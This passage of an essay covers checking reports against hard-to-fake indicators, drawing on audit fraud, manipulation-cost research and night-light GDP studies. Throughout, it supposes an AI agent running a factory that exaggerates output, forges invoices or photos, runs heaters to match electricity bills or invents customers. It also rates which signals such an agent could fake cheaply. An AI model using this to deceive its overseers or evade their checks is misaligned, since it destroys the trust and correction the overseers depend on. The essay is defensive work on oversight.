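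Seals and accounts cannot reveal material that the operator never declared. A plant that processes extra fuel and leaves it out of the books can have a perfect material balance. Inspectors therefore wipe surfaces with ultraclean cotton and send the swabs to laboratories, which can analyse single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Inspectors may also swab their own hands and clothes before going in, to check whether they are carrying contamination.

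An overseer of the heat pump factory could use most of these methods. They could count lorries with a camera at the gate, and a seal on the finished-goods store would show whether last week's count is still valid. The equivalent of a swab is looking for traces of unreported work, such as boxes for a product that the agent never mentioned.

### Ten million dollars of drugs that did not exist

Accountants learned to check for physical stock partly because of McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company whose accounts at the end of 1937 included about $10 million of stock and $9 million of customers' debts that did not exist. The American Institute of Accountants (1939) gave these figures in a letter to its members. *Case 1*, by Henselmann and Hofmann, puts the fictitious items at more than 20% of the company's stated assets.

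The company's president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica. He ran the fraud with three brothers, all under false names. They invented a business that supposedly bought raw drugs from five suppliers in Canada, left the drugs in the suppliers' warehouses and sold them abroad through an agent. The brothers forged the orders, invoices, shipping notices and bank statements. Time's *Price, Water-house Pays* reports that when the truth came out, someone at the auditing firm, Price Waterhouse, exclaimed that the fake operation was "the best-run department in the business".

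The auditors spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 accounts, about ten years of work for one person. They compared stock lists with purchase invoices, and debts with copies of bills and records of later payments. Suppliers also confirmed the stock in letters posted directly to the auditors' offices. But the suppliers were shells run by the conspirators, so all of this evidence came from the same few people. The auditors talked to Coster about writing to the customers, but he asked them not to, and they didn't.

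The company's treasurer, Julian Thompson, found the fraud by following up a different consequence of the claim. Time's *Drug Mystery* reported that he was checking the company's insurance in late 1938 when he noticed that it didn't cover the raw drugs. Coster told him the sales agent handled that. Thompson then took the agent's credit reports to Dun & Bradstreet, the firm that had supposedly written them, and learned that they were forged. The warehouses turned out to be only addresses, and one of the addresses was a stenographer's.

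Ten million dollars' worth of drugs should have had an insurance policy, a building and people to move the crates. The department also had more than 700 customer balances but, according to the American Institute of Accountants, no bad debts and no refunds or discounts for dissatisfied customers. Real businesses have some of these, and the brothers had either forgotten to forge them or thought that their absence would look good.

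The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, ordered hearings in December 1938. The resulting report, described by the SEC (1940), ran to 501 pages. The accounting profession changed its rules before the report came out. From 1939, auditors were expected to attend the stock count, test part of it themselves and write directly to debtors, wherever practicable and reasonable. Some companies went further. Time reported that the distiller Schenley hired consulting engineers to inspect its $44 million of stock in person.

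Attending a stock count would probably have exposed McKesson's fraud, because the auditor would have found a stenographer and no drugs. Writing to the debtors would have been less certain to work, because conspirators who could forge letters from suppliers could also have forged them from customers, although 700 balances would have required a lot of letters. An auditor therefore has to confirm independently that the customer exists, without relying on the company for the address. Real customers are likely to object if the company overstates their debts, because they don't want to pay money they don't owe, but they have less reason to object if it records too little.

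For the heat pump factory, too, an overseer should pick some of the 10,000 pumps, get the buyers' contact details from a source other than the agent's files, and ask whether the pumps arrived. Inspecting the stock can also mislead, as the salad oil fraud of the 1960s showed.

### Claims that leave no usable trace

Some results can't be counted because they are events that didn't happen. An agent might report, for example, that its maintenance programme prevented six breakdowns. New bearings and technicians' visits would show that the maintenance took place, but not that it prevented any breakdowns.

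The overseer can sometimes create the missing evidence with a comparison. Suppose 12% of machines normally break down each year and the agent claims to have halved that rate. The overseer could choose 100 machines at random for the programme and leave another 100 alone. If the claim is true, we would expect about 6 breakdowns in the first group and 12 in the second in a year. But even if the programme did nothing, there would be a more than 10% chance of the first group having at least six fewer breakdowns. With 1,000 machines in each group, the expected numbers are 60 and 120, and luck would almost never produce a difference of 60. A small company may not own enough machines for a conclusive test.

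When real threats are rare, the overseer can test the agent with harmless imitations. If an agent reports that it blocks fraudulent emails, the overseer can send 100 imitations and count how many reach the staff. As with defects planted in a file review, this works only if the agent doesn't recognise the test.

Advice is easier to check if the agent has to attach predictions to it. If a company follows an agent's advice not to open a shop on a particular corner, it is hard to test whether the advice was right. But if the agent also predicted that fewer than 200 people an hour would pass that corner on a Saturday, a person with a clicker can test that in an afternoon. One correct prediction means little, but out of a hundred predictions that the agent gave an 80% chance, about 80 should come true. The work behind a plan also leaves traces. If a plan cites quotes from twelve builders, the overseer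 can catch an invented quote by phoning the builders, though the plan could still be a bad one.

Sometimes an overseer can't work out what physical evidence a true claim would leave, as when an agent reports that its advice prevented a strike. The overseer should then record the claim as unverified and give no reward for it. Otherwise the agent has a reason to make more claims that nobody can check.

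## Choosing indicators that are costly to fake

If the heat pump factory built only 7,000 pumps but reported 10,000, the agent could still make the electricity bill look right by running heaters in an empty hall. The 3,000 missing pumps would have used 180 MWh, which would cost $27,000 at an illustrative price of $150 per MWh. To match the freight records, the agent would have to pay hauliers to move 360 tonnes of something else, such as sand, for perhaps $15,000 plus the price of the sand. Matching the customers' payments would take $6 million, though the factory would get it back if it controlled the companies posing as customers.

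*Manipulation cost* is what it costs the reporter to move an indicator without producing the outcome, minus anything the reporter recovers. Sending money round in a circle, as Nanning did, therefore costs little more than the bank's fees. An overseer should compare this cost with what the reporter gains from being believed. Nobody would spend $27,000 on heating an empty hall to win a $10,000 bonus, but they might to get a $500,000 loan, so the same meter reading is good evidence when deciding on the bonus but poor evidence when deciding on the loan.

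An overseer should also find out who records the indicator and who chooses which records to pass on. Bird and Frug (2025), in *Keeping in the dark with hard evidence*, study an agent that can show a decision-maker only genuine, verifiable evidence but can choose which evidence to show. Under some conditions, the agent can still mislead the decision-maker almost without limit. For example, a factory could forward only the real weighbridge tickets from its busiest weeks, so the overseer should get the full set from the haulier.

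An indicator is also harder to fake if manipulating it leaves other traces. Heaters that run all night show up in the hourly meter readings but use no steel, so an agent that wants to hide them has to fake the steel records too. The choice also depends on how closely the indicator follows the outcome and whether the agent knows that the overseer uses it.

### Why the closest indicator can be the wrong one

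Having followed the outcome closely in the past is not enough reason to choose an indicator. By Goodhart's law, an indicator that is easy to change may stop following the outcome once it is tied to a reward.

Economic theory gives reasons both for using such indicators and for distrusting them. Holmström showed in 1979 that a principal should use any information that has signal, as Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) put it in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. If the overseer already knows a measure x, a further signal s is worthless only if

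P(s | x, the agent worked) = P(s | x, the agent shirked)

By this standard, even a fairly unreliable indicator is worth having. But this result depends on the assumption that the agent can affect the signal only by changing how much it works.

Michael Spence's 1973 work on signalling explains when a signal can survive a reward. It has to cost dishonest reporters more than honest ones, and the reward R has to lie between the two costs:

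cost to an honest reporter < R < cost to a dishonest reporter

A bakery that bought flour might pay $5 for a weighbridge ticket, because the loaded lorry is passing anyway. A bakery that bought none would have to hire a lorry and fill it with sand to get the same ticket, for perhaps $300. The ticket is good evidence if it earns the bakery $100, but not if it earns $1,000, because faking it would then be profitable.

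Spence's condition is harder to meet when some reporters are better at gaming than others. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) distinguish a reporter's natural action, which is what it would do if nobody drew conclusions from the action, from its gaming ability, which is how easily it can do more. A high reading can come from either. As the stakes rise, readings become more informative about gaming ability and less informative about natural actions. Frankel and Kartik also find that showing the readings to more observers can make them less informative for those already using them. For example, if a bank starts lending on the basis of weighbridge tickets, an overseer who already used the tickets may have to trust them less.

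A simple model shows how fast this can happen. Suppose each unit of an indicator earns the reporter β, and faking m units costs cm²/2γ, where c measures how hard the indicator is to fake and γ is the reporter's gaming ability. The reporter keeps faking until another unit costs as much as it earns, so

observed level = natural level + γβ/c

If gaming ability is unrelated to the natural level, the share of the variation in the indicator that reflects natural levels is

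variance of natural levels / (variance of natural levels + (β/c)² × variance of γ)

If that share is a half, doubling the reward reduces it to a fifth.

### Paying Kenyans to change how they use their phones

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured manipulation costs by experiment. Working with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they put an app on the phones of 1,557 people. It recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use, much as some Kenyan lenders do to decide who gets a small loan. In some weeks participants received a flat payment, so the researchers could observe their ordinary behaviour. In other weeks the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) per incoming call. The more people changed a behaviour in response to a given payment, the lower its estimated manipulation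 cost.

Björkegren and colleagues estimate that paying a typical participant one cent per action would produce about 29 more texts sent in a week, 27 more texts received, two more calls made or one more call received. Texts were far easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing texts and calls were easier than incoming ones, though only slightly for texts, perhaps because friends text back. Complex measures, such as how much a person's talk time varies, were harder to manipulate than simple ones, such as average talk time. That comparison is less exact, because an extra text and an extra second on the average call are not changes of the same size.

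Some of the features that best predicted income or intelligence were easy to fake. One was the phone's average battery level, which anyone can raise by leaving the phone plugged in.

In the last stage, the app paid people up to 1,000 shillings for being classified as, for example, a high earner. Some participants faced an ordinary rule, which used a few features chosen for how well they had predicted the answer in the weeks without rewards. Others faced a robust rule, whose weights were meant to predict best after people changed their behavior in response. For income, the robust rule cut the weight on each text sent by almost three quarters but the weight on each call made by only 13%. The researchers also varied whether participants saw the formula.

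Across all the characteristics tested, publishing the formula raised the ordinary rule's typical error from $3.78 to $4.64, or 23%. The robust rule's error when published was $4.13, 9.3% above the ordinary rule's error when secret. These percentages are imprecise, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 points, and they have changed between drafts. The 2020 draft gave 23% and about 8%, and *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) gave 17% and 6%. The robust rule did better in all three versions. But for income alone, its advantage could easily be due to chance, and phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income even before anyone gamed the formula.

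### How the weights change

An invented example shows the effect on the weights. Suppose an overseer pays many workshops $1 per unit of output, as estimated from two indicators, thank-you messages from customers and weighed freight. The indicators vary independently, and each is measured in points above or below its usual level, with a standard deviation of 1. In months without rewards, the best estimate of output is 2 × messages + 1 × freight. Half of the workshops never fake anything. For the other half, faking m points of messages costs m²/2 dollars, and faking m points of freight costs 5m² dollars.

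At these weights, a workshop that fakes adds 2 points of messages and 0.1 points of freight, which raises its estimated output by 4.1 units. If every workshop did so, the overseer could subtract 4.1 from each estimate and lose no accuracy, although the workshops would waste a lot of effort. Because only half of them fake, the overseer can do no better than subtract the average, 2.05. That leaves the fakers' estimates 2.05 too high and the honest workshops' 2.05 too low, a squared error of 4.2.

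Better weights w₁ (for messages) and w₂ (for freight) make the following as small as possible:

(2 − w₁)² + (1 − w₂)² + ¼(w₁² + w₂²/10)²

The first two terms are the cost of using the indicators less than their information deserves. The last is the error from gaming.

| Rule | Weight on messages | Weight on freight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores gaming when setting weights | 2 | 1 | 4.2 |
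| Drops messages | 0 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Anticipates gaming | 1.16 | 0.93 | 1.2 |

Dropping the messages, the easily faked indicator, is hardly better than trusting them fully, because they still contain information about output. Holmström's point holds here even though the agent can fake the messages. But if they were ten times easier to fake, their best weight would be only 0.31, with an error of 3.1. Dropping them would then be a reasonable shortcut, while leaving their weight at 2 would produce an error of about 400.

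The overseer also has to stick to the new weights. Workshops fake fewer messages when the weight on messages is 1.16, so a fresh analysis of the resulting data would put the best weight at about 1.48. Raising it to that level would bring the faking back. In *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik recommend that a designer who can commit to a rule give manipulable data less weight than looks best afterwards. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, an ordinary rule was re-estimated after every round of gaming. After 1,000 rounds, it was still alternating between high and low weights on the indicator that was easiest to game.

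### Raising the pass mark

Many decisions are simply yes or no, such as whether to accept a batch of chemicals. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024), in *Score-based mechanisms*, distinguish the natural score, which a reporter would get without interfering, from the score it submits. They call evidence "semi-hard" if falsifying it is possible but costs something. If passing is worth V to the reporter and each false point costs k, no reporter will fake more than V/k points. An overseer who wants to keep out every unqualified reporter can therefore set

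pass mark = true standard + V/k

Suppose the chemical has to be 95% pure, passing is worth $1,000 to the agent, and faking each extra percentage point costs it $500. The pass mark should then be 97%, because the agent could fake up to two points without losing money.

A seller whose batch really is 96% pure now has to overstate its purity by a point to pass. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" because it can lead to better decisions. But it is awkward to rely on this with an AI agent, because an agent that never falsifies anything would have its good batch rejected. A higher pass mark also doesn't make sense if the agent responds by purifying the chemical. Qiu and Shan find in *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) that tests should be stricter than the true standard when agents fake their results, but not when they really improve.

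One way to make faking more expensive without penalising honest agents is to measure over a longer period. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) studied contracts on Polymarket, a prediction market, that paid out according to the price of Bitcoin. After Polymarket launched a five-minute contract, some traders manipulated the price at the moment that decided the payout. They hardly did so with fifteen-minute contracts. Likewise, faking electricity use costs more when an overseer checks a whole month rather than a single afternoon.

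### Rating signals for work run by an AI agent

How hard an indicator is to fake will differ between an AI agent and people in Nairobi, because an AI agent can produce paperwork with almost no effort but has to pay somebody to load a lorry. The ratings below are judgments about a typical AI-run business, and nobody has measured them.

Rough judgments can still be useful. In the online appendix to the Kenyan study, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) describe asking 171 people, mostly online survey workers, to guess how much each phone behaviour would respond to payment. The guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs. Yet in simulations, they improved the income rule about four fifths as much as the measured costs did, though they made no real difference to the rule that predicted intelligence.

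| Signal | Who records it | How to fake it | What the faking leaves behind | How well it follows the outcome | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to customers the overseer picked | Overseer | Recruit many people to lie | Accomplices who may talk | Closely, for deliveries | Strong |
| Surprise stock count | Overseer | Borrow goods or fill empty boxes | Hire and transport bills | Closely, on that day | Strong |
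| Laboratory assay of a sample the overseer took | Laboratory | Put good material wherever the overseer might sample | Purchases of that material | Closely for quality, not for quantity | Strong |
| Weighed freight | Haulier | Ship sand | Drivers, fuel and a recipient with no use for sand | Closely, for heavy goods | Fair to strong |
| Bank settlement | Bank | Send money round in a circle | Matching outgoing payments | Closely for sales, after a delay | Fair, or strong if the overseer also sees outgoing payments |
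| Metered electricity | Power company | Run heaters | Use at odd hours, no matching materials | Loosely | Fair |
| Parts bought | Supplier | Buy parts and resell them | Payments from the resale | Only as an upper limit | Fair |
| Activity log the agent can't edit | Overseer's system | Go through the motions | A record of pointless actions | Closely for digital work, barely for physical work | Strong for digital work |
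| The agent's own log | Agent | Edit it | Little or nothing | Closely if honest | Weak |
| Invoice the agent supplies | Agent | Write one | Nothing, unless the overseer calls the issuer | Loosely | Weak |
| Photograph the agent supplies | Agent | Generate one or reuse an old one | Little or nothing | Loosely | Weak |

Small changes in how the overseer collects a signal can change how hard the signal is to fake. If the agent mails a sample to a laboratory, the analysis will be just as accurate as if the overseer had collected the sample, but the result will show only that the agent had one good sample.

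Ratings can also go out of date. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026) criticise models that treat manipulation costs as fixed, because current decisions affect future costs. An agent that has set up twenty fake customers can reuse them next month with almost no extra effort.

### Keeping one indicator undisclosed

An agent has no reason to fake an indicator if it doesn't know anyone is checking it. In Kenya, participants who knew about a reward but not the formula used to calculate it often guessed wrong. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% when participants could see the formula.

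The overseer of the heat pump factory could therefore tell the agent about most of the indicators but keep one secret, such as the weight of cardboard the recycling firm collects. If freight and payments rise by a fifth while the cardboard stays the same, something may be wrong. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that an online platform can easily fool a regulator who checks its answers against public data, which is a related reason to keep some evidence private.

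The overseer should never base rewards or penalties directly on the hidden indicator, because the agent could work out the indicator from the pattern of payments. A suspicious reading should lead only to an inspection, and any penalty should depend on what the inspection finds. The agent might still notice that inspectors come whenever there is little cardboard, but adding inspections at random times makes this pattern harder to spot. The overseer could also draw the hidden indicator at random each month from a pool of ten. If each indicator costs $5,000 to fake, the agent would have to spend $50,000 to be sure of faking the right one.

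Secret rules can be discovered. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months studying an African phone lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards, worked out its rule, took $30,000 in one day and vanished. A capable AI agent might not need to experiment, because its training data probably include many articles about checking output against electricity and freight, and it may have access to the overseer's email.

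Secrecy can also be unfair to the business that owns the agent, which can't dispute evidence it never sees. It isn't always the best way to make faking harder, either. In Qiu and Shan's model, an overseer with two tests can make faking harder by keeping their order secret. But if the overseer can make the tests themselves stricter, announcing a fixed order works better because it lets more of the qualified agents pass.

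It is therefore safer to choose indicators that would still be useful if the agent found out about them. In Kenya, the robust rule, which takes this precaution, predicted at least as well as the ordinary one even when both were secret.

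## Learning the normal relation between indicator and outcome

*Calibration* means using cases in which the overseer knows the outcome to learn how an indicator normally moves with it. The result is often an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. If electricity use normally rises by 0.8% for each 1% of growth, the 10% rise in Liaoning's electricity use in 2006 implies growth of 12.5%, and the reported growth of 12.8% looks about right. If it normally rises by 1.2%, the same rise implies growth of only 8.3%.

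Economists have done this most thoroughly with the light that satellites record at night.

### Measuring growth from space

American military weather satellites have photographed the Earth at night since the 1970s to find moonlit clouds. They also pick up street lamps and lit windows. Each satellite passes over every place once a night, between 8:30 and 10 pm. Government scientists throw out the nights spoiled by cloud, moonlight, aurora or forest fires, which leaves about 39 nights a year for a typical place. They average the remaining nights and assign a brightness from 0 to 63 to each patch of less than a square kilometre.

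Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, compared this light with the official GDP of 188 countries from 1992 to 2008. Their basic equation is

growth in GDP = constant + ψ × growth in light + error

"Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space" estimates ψ, the elasticity of GDP with respect to night-time light, at 0.28 from yearly data and 0.32 from each country's total growth between 1992–93 and 2005–06. So if a country's light grows by 10% more than other countries', its GDP tends to grow by about 3% more. The yearly estimate allows for a different normal brightness in each country and a different worldwide brightness in each year, so a new satellite that makes the whole world look brighter doesn't count as growth.

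Henderson and colleagues estimate that light grows by about 1.15% for each 1% of growth in true income, so an elasticity of 0.3 does not mean that light grows three times as fast as income. If light were a perfect indicator, 10% more light would imply almost 9% more income. The elasticity implies only about 3% because much of the unusual change in a country's light has nothing to do with income. It may come from errors in the satellite readings, or from growth in steelmaking, which gives off more light than growth in software. The best guess is therefore much closer to average growth than the light alone would suggest.

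They also checked whether light falls when output does, since a town might leave its lamps on during a recession. Unusual falls in light were associated with falls in GDP as strongly as unusual rises were with rises. Even so, light explained only about a fifth of the yearly variation in GDP that remained after accounting for country and year.

### Myanmar's growth, with numbers

Light is most useful where official statistics are poor. The World Bank graded the statistics of low- and middle-income countries from 0 to 10, and 30 of the countries in the study scored 3 or less. One of them, Myanmar, reported average growth of 10.02% a year from 1992–93 to 2005–06, which would have made its economy almost three and a half times as large in thirteen years.

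For low- and middle-income countries, the fitted equation for total growth over the thirteen years was

growth in GDP = 0.365 + 0.327 × growth in light

Both kinds of growth are changes in natural logarithms. The published results imply that Myanmar's measured light rose by about 17%, or 0.159 in logarithms. That gives estimated growth of 0.365 + 0.327 × 0.159 = 0.417 over the period, or 3.26% a year. Most of this comes from the constant, 0.365. A country whose measured light hadn't changed would get an estimate of 2.8% a year, because that was typical of such countries over the period.

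Henderson and colleagues then took a weighted average of the two growth rates, with a weight of 0.48 on the official one and 0.52 on the one from light:

| Country | Official growth (% a year) | Growth implied by light | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 10.02 | 3.26 | 6.48 |
| Vietnam | 7.60 | 5.80 | 6.67 |
| Liberia | 6.75 | 7.03 | 6.89 |
| Burundi | −0.71 | 2.89 | 1.13 |

If two estimates have independent errors, the most accurate average weights each by the other's share of the total error variance. In these 30 countries, the official figures had an estimated error variance of 0.037, and the published parameters imply 0.0347 for the estimates from light. The weight on light is therefore 0.037 / (0.037 + 0.0347), or about 0.52. Each estimate is typically wrong by about one and a half percentage points of growth a year, and the average by about one point. Averaging would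 help less if both estimates tended to be wrong in the same direction.

The data alone do not determine the weights. Henderson and colleagues had to assume what share of the variation in official growth was real among countries with better statistics, and they chose 90%. Assuming 100% instead raises the weight on official figures in the other 30 countries to 0.56 and puts Myanmar's estimated growth at 7.0%, while assuming 60% lowers the weight to 0.26 and gives an estimate of 5.0%.

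An overseer shouldn't take every gap between a report and the physical evidence as a sign of lying. Burundi's government, for example, reported a shrinking economy when the country's lights at night implied growth. Civil war had probably made the official statistics less reliable, but part of the gap would have appeared even if they had been perfect. Estimates based on light stay close to the average, so they are too high for countries that actually did badly and too low for those that did well.

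Averaging is also the wrong way to correct for lies. It works when the official errors are honest and about as likely to be too high as too low. Henderson and colleagues remark that Myanmar had "a governing regime that would not be averse to exaggerating GDP growth". If the regime made up part of its reported 10.02% growth, a weighted average would still include nearly half of the made-up part.

### Do autocracies exaggerate?

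Martinez (2017), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used light to look for deliberate exaggeration. An earlier draft, Martinez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (2017), sets out the method, which starts from the same data and equation as Henderson and colleagues'. It covers 179 countries and adds a measure of how autocratic each one is:

log GDP = a × log light + b × autocracy + c × (autocracy × log light) + country and year effects

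If autocracy is scored from 0 for the freest countries to 1 for the least free, the elasticity is a in the freest countries and a + c in the least free. Martinez found a positive c, which means that the same growth in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies than in freer countries.

To estimate the exaggeration, suppose that 10% more light goes with 2% more reported GDP in democracies and 2.7% more in autocracies (figures invented to keep the arithmetic simple). If light follows true output in the same way everywhere, and democracies report honestly, the autocracies' true growth was also 2%, so they overstated it by 0.7 / 2, or 35%. Martinez's estimate in the December 2021 version is about the same. The April 2018 draft put the overstatement in the most autocratic countries at 15% to 30%, so the finding that autocracies exaggerate is more certain than any particular percentage.

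The estimate is also an average, so it doesn't show how much any one government exaggerates. Correcting for it can still change comparisons between groups of countries. In the official figures, only four of the twenty fastest-growing countries from 1992 to 2008 were classed as free by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights. After the draft's correction, the top twenty included nine free countries.

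The equation already controls for each country's usual brightness, but growth in autocracies might still produce less light for each dollar of output, for instance if it happens in places without electricity. This could explain the result. Martinez therefore allowed the elasticity to vary with the make-up of the economy, urbanisation, access to electricity, income and the quality of the statistics office, and the difference between autocracies and democracies remained. This makes the alternative explanation less likely, though a difference that nobody measured could still be responsible.

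Better evidence comes from comparing times when governments had more or less to gain by exaggerating. The difference was larger in years when light suggested weak growth and in the year before an election. Some poor countries had a reason to avoid looking richer, because they would lose grants and cheap loans from the World Bank's fund for poor countries once their income passed a threshold. Among countries that were initially eligible for the fund, the difference appeared only after they crossed the threshold. There is no obvious reason for the relation between a country's street lighting and its output to change at exactly that point.

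The difference was also larger in countries without an elected legislature or a constitutional court, and it was absent in countries that had signed up to the International Monetary Fund's stricter standard for publishing data.

Finally, Martinez split GDP into its parts. The difference appeared in government spending and investment, where we would expect to find exaggeration because statisticians take those figures largely from the government's own records. It did not appear in exports or imports, which trading partners also record, or in household consumption, which surveys can check. Another possible explanation is that autocracies really spend more on things that give off little light, such as soldiers' pay, and that governments everywhere tend to spend more before elections. This could account for the results on spending and elections, but it less easily explains the result on foreign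 aid.

### When the satellites change

All of this relies on the satellites measuring light the same way every year, which they don't. In *Illuminating the Global South*, Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025) describe the problems and build a corrected series for 1992 to 2023.

The older data come from six satellites with different sensors, and the sensors get worse with age. Adjusting for the year removes changes that affect every country equally, but not saturation, which affects bright places more. Once a city centre reaches 63, the top of the scale, it can double its lighting without any change in the data. In Africa, the share of lit patches at 55 or above rose from 2.8% in 1992 to 10% in 2012, so the places that grew most were the ones where the indicator was starting to fail. Chiovelli and colleagues replaced these readings with estimates based on the few years with unsaturated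 data.

Light also spills over into neighbouring patches, partly because the sensor can misplace it by up to three kilometres. Correcting for this raised the share of the world's patches counted as dark in 1992 from 92% to 95%.

The largest break came around 2013, when researchers moved to a newer satellite system that is sharper and doesn't saturate. If the two series were joined directly, the change of sensor would look like a change in the world. Chiovelli and colleagues used the data from 2013, when both systems were running all year, to train a machine-learning model that converts new readings into what the old satellites would have shown. They tested the method by training it on the partial overlap in 2012 and comparing its predictions for 2013 with the old satellites' actual readings.

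The corrected light series follows local living standards better than the uncorrected one, especially over time and in small areas, but the corrections make little difference for large regions. Earlier studies disagree about how well light tracks change. It tracked change in India, but its link with GDP was weak outside the cities in Indonesia, China and South Africa, at least until 2013. Other researchers found that light distinguishes rich places from poor ones well but is a much worse guide to whether a place has become richer. An overseer who wants to check a claim of improvement should therefore calibrate the indicator on known improvements. An electricity meter that distinguishes a busy factory from a quiet one may still not register a 5% rise in output.

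### Did Russia's economy shrink?

According to official figures, Russia's economy grew by about 13% between 2020 and 2024. In May 2026, Sweden's foreign minister wrote in the New York Times that Sweden's estimate from night lights was a contraction of about 8% (Malmer Stenergard, 2026, *I’m the Foreign Minister of Sweden. Don’t Overestimate Russia*). The article doesn't cite a study or give an elasticity or a margin of error, and it concedes that not everyone agrees with Sweden's view of Russian statistics.

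Nobody can check the figure without knowing the elasticity the analysts used. They would get this result if they saw Russia's light fall by 8% and assumed that output moves one for one with light. But with the elasticity of 0.3 that Henderson and colleagues recommend for predicting GDP, an 8% fall in light implies output only 2.5% lower than if the light had stayed the same. For output to be 8% lower, the light would have to fall by about a quarter. Unchanged light also doesn't imply zero growth, as the constant in the equation for Myanmar showed. But nobody should expect that constant to hold for Russia in the 2020s.

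Other studies of Russia's lights found weakness, but no clear sign of an 8% contraction. Hande, Patnaik and colleagues (2025), in *The economies of Russia and Ukraine in the war*, corrected for cloud, aurora and gas flares, and found that Russia's total light was roughly the same in January 2025 as in January 2022. Because military spending had risen sharply, they infer that the civilian economy had declined. Barbakadze, Fidrmuc and colleagues (2026), in *Russia’s Wartime Economy*, found an overall slowdown after the invasion, worst in the west and north-west.

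The choice of dates also matters. Xataka On reports that Sweden's finance minister, Elisabeth Svantesson, had earlier pointed to satellite images in which Moscow looked dimmer in 2023 than in 2021. In Hande and colleagues' data, Russia as a whole reached its low point in 2023 and then recovered somewhat.

Martinez's correction doesn't produce a contraction either. Dividing Russia's 13% by 1.35 leaves growth of almost 10%. A rough calculation by the Florence School of Banking and Finance, based on his approach, gave growth of 2.3% for 2024, compared with the official 4.1%. Such a correction can never turn growth into decline, so it would fail to detect a slump that a government reported as growth.

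There are also good reasons to doubt that a relation learned in peacetime holds in a country at war. Armies bring lights with them, which Hande and colleagues think may explain why the regions near the front stayed surprisingly bright. A city that blacks out its streets against drones would go dark even if its output stayed the same, and a factory that switches from furniture to shells may produce more with the same lighting. Changes in lamps can also alter the relation. Adjusting for the year corrects for a worldwide change in lighting technology, but not for a change in one country. If a country fits its street lamps with better shades, it will look poorer from space even though its pavements are as bright as before.

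Another check is to recalculate real growth with a different estimate of inflation. Statisticians calculate real growth by removing price rises from the growth in the money value of output, so understating inflation overstates growth. Econbrowser's *Russian GDP in Question* (2026) applies a higher estimate of inflation by Vlasiuk and colleagues and finds Russian GDP about 1.5 points below its 2021 level, while the official figures put it 7.3 points above. The Stockholm Institute of Transition Economics' *Financing the Russian War Economy* (2025) also estimates that inflation is higher than reported, at closer to 20% than the official 9–10%, but still treats modest real growth as possible.

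In one of its arguments, the Institute calibrates its estimate of Russian inflation to the pre-war gap between interest rates and inflation. Russia's central bank was charging 21% interest, so with the same gap, inflation would have been about 20%. But a central bank trying to cool down a war economy may well keep that gap unusually wide, in which case this method would overestimate inflation.

Together, these estimates make it likely that Russia grew more slowly than it reported. They don't establish that its economy shrank by 8%. Sweden could help others check that figure by publishing its method.

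### Calibrating indicators for an AI agent

The overseer of the heat pump factory expects a month of 10,000 pumps to use 750 MWh of electricity. The overseer should base that expectation on months when they had someone count the pumps. The numbers in the following example are also invented.

Suppose the overseer picked twelve months at random and had every pump counted. Output averaged 8,000 pumps a month, with a standard deviation of 1,000. Electricity use was 150 MWh plus 60 kWh per pump, give or take 30 MWh. The agent now reports 10,000 pumps for a month when nobody counted, and the meter shows 660 MWh.

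Solving the formula for output gives (660 − 150) / 0.06 = 8,500 pumps. The best estimate is a little closer to the average, for the same reason as with night lights. Changes in output normally move the electricity bill by about 60 MWh and everything else moves it by 30 MWh, so 60² / (60² + 30²), or 80%, of the variation in the bill reflects output. The overseer should therefore add only 80% of the difference between 8,500 and the usual 8,000 to the usual figure, which gives 8,400 pumps. The report differs from this estimate by 1,600 pumps, and the estimate has a standard error of about 470.

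An honest agent that has had a record month would report more than this method estimates. If the factory really had built 10,000 pumps and used exactly 750 MWh, the method would estimate 9,600, which is 400 below the honest report. It would therefore be unfair to divide the whole gap of 1,600 by 470 and conclude that the report is more than three standard errors too high.

It is better to test a report by using it to predict the indicator. If the agent built 10,000 pumps, the meter should show 750 MWh, but it shows 90 MWh less. The prediction has a standard error of about 36 MWh, more than the usual 30, because the overseer had only twelve months of data to learn from and few of those months were as busy as the agent claims this one was. A shortfall of two and a half standard errors would happen by chance in about one in sixty months of honest reporting, so the overseer has good reason to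 send someone to count the pumps.

The counted months should include some with low output. If the factory has a furnace that burns the same amount of gas however little the factory builds, the overseer can't learn from twelve good months that the gas meter is useless as an indicator. If output never drops on its own, the overseer can order a week at half capacity and see which indicators fall.

### Recalibrating

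New machinery can make an honest agent look dishonest or hide an exaggeration. Suppose a factory normally uses 150 MWh regardless of output, plus 60 kWh per pump, so building 10,000 pumps takes 750 MWh. If better machines cut the use per pump to 45 kWh, 10,000 pumps take only 600 MWh, and the old formula would give an estimate of 7,500 pumps. If worse machines raise it to 80 kWh, building 7,500 pumps takes 750 MWh, so a false report of 10,000 would match the old formula.

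The overseer should therefore recalibrate whenever the machines, the product or the meter changes. When the power company replaces the meter, it should run the old and new ones side by side for a few weeks so that their readings can be compared, as in the year when both satellite systems were working. Replacing the AI model that runs the factory may also change the relation, even if the new model is honest. For example, the new model might leave on machines that the previous one switched off between batches.

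Counting the pumps in a few random months every year helps the overseer notice changes that are gradual or that nobody reports. It also helps to tell changes in technology from exaggeration. If the machines have become more efficient, electricity use per pump will look too low in the counted months as well. If electricity use per pump looks normal in the counted months but too low for the reported output in the others, the agent is probably exaggerating when nobody counts.

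### If the calibration cases were false

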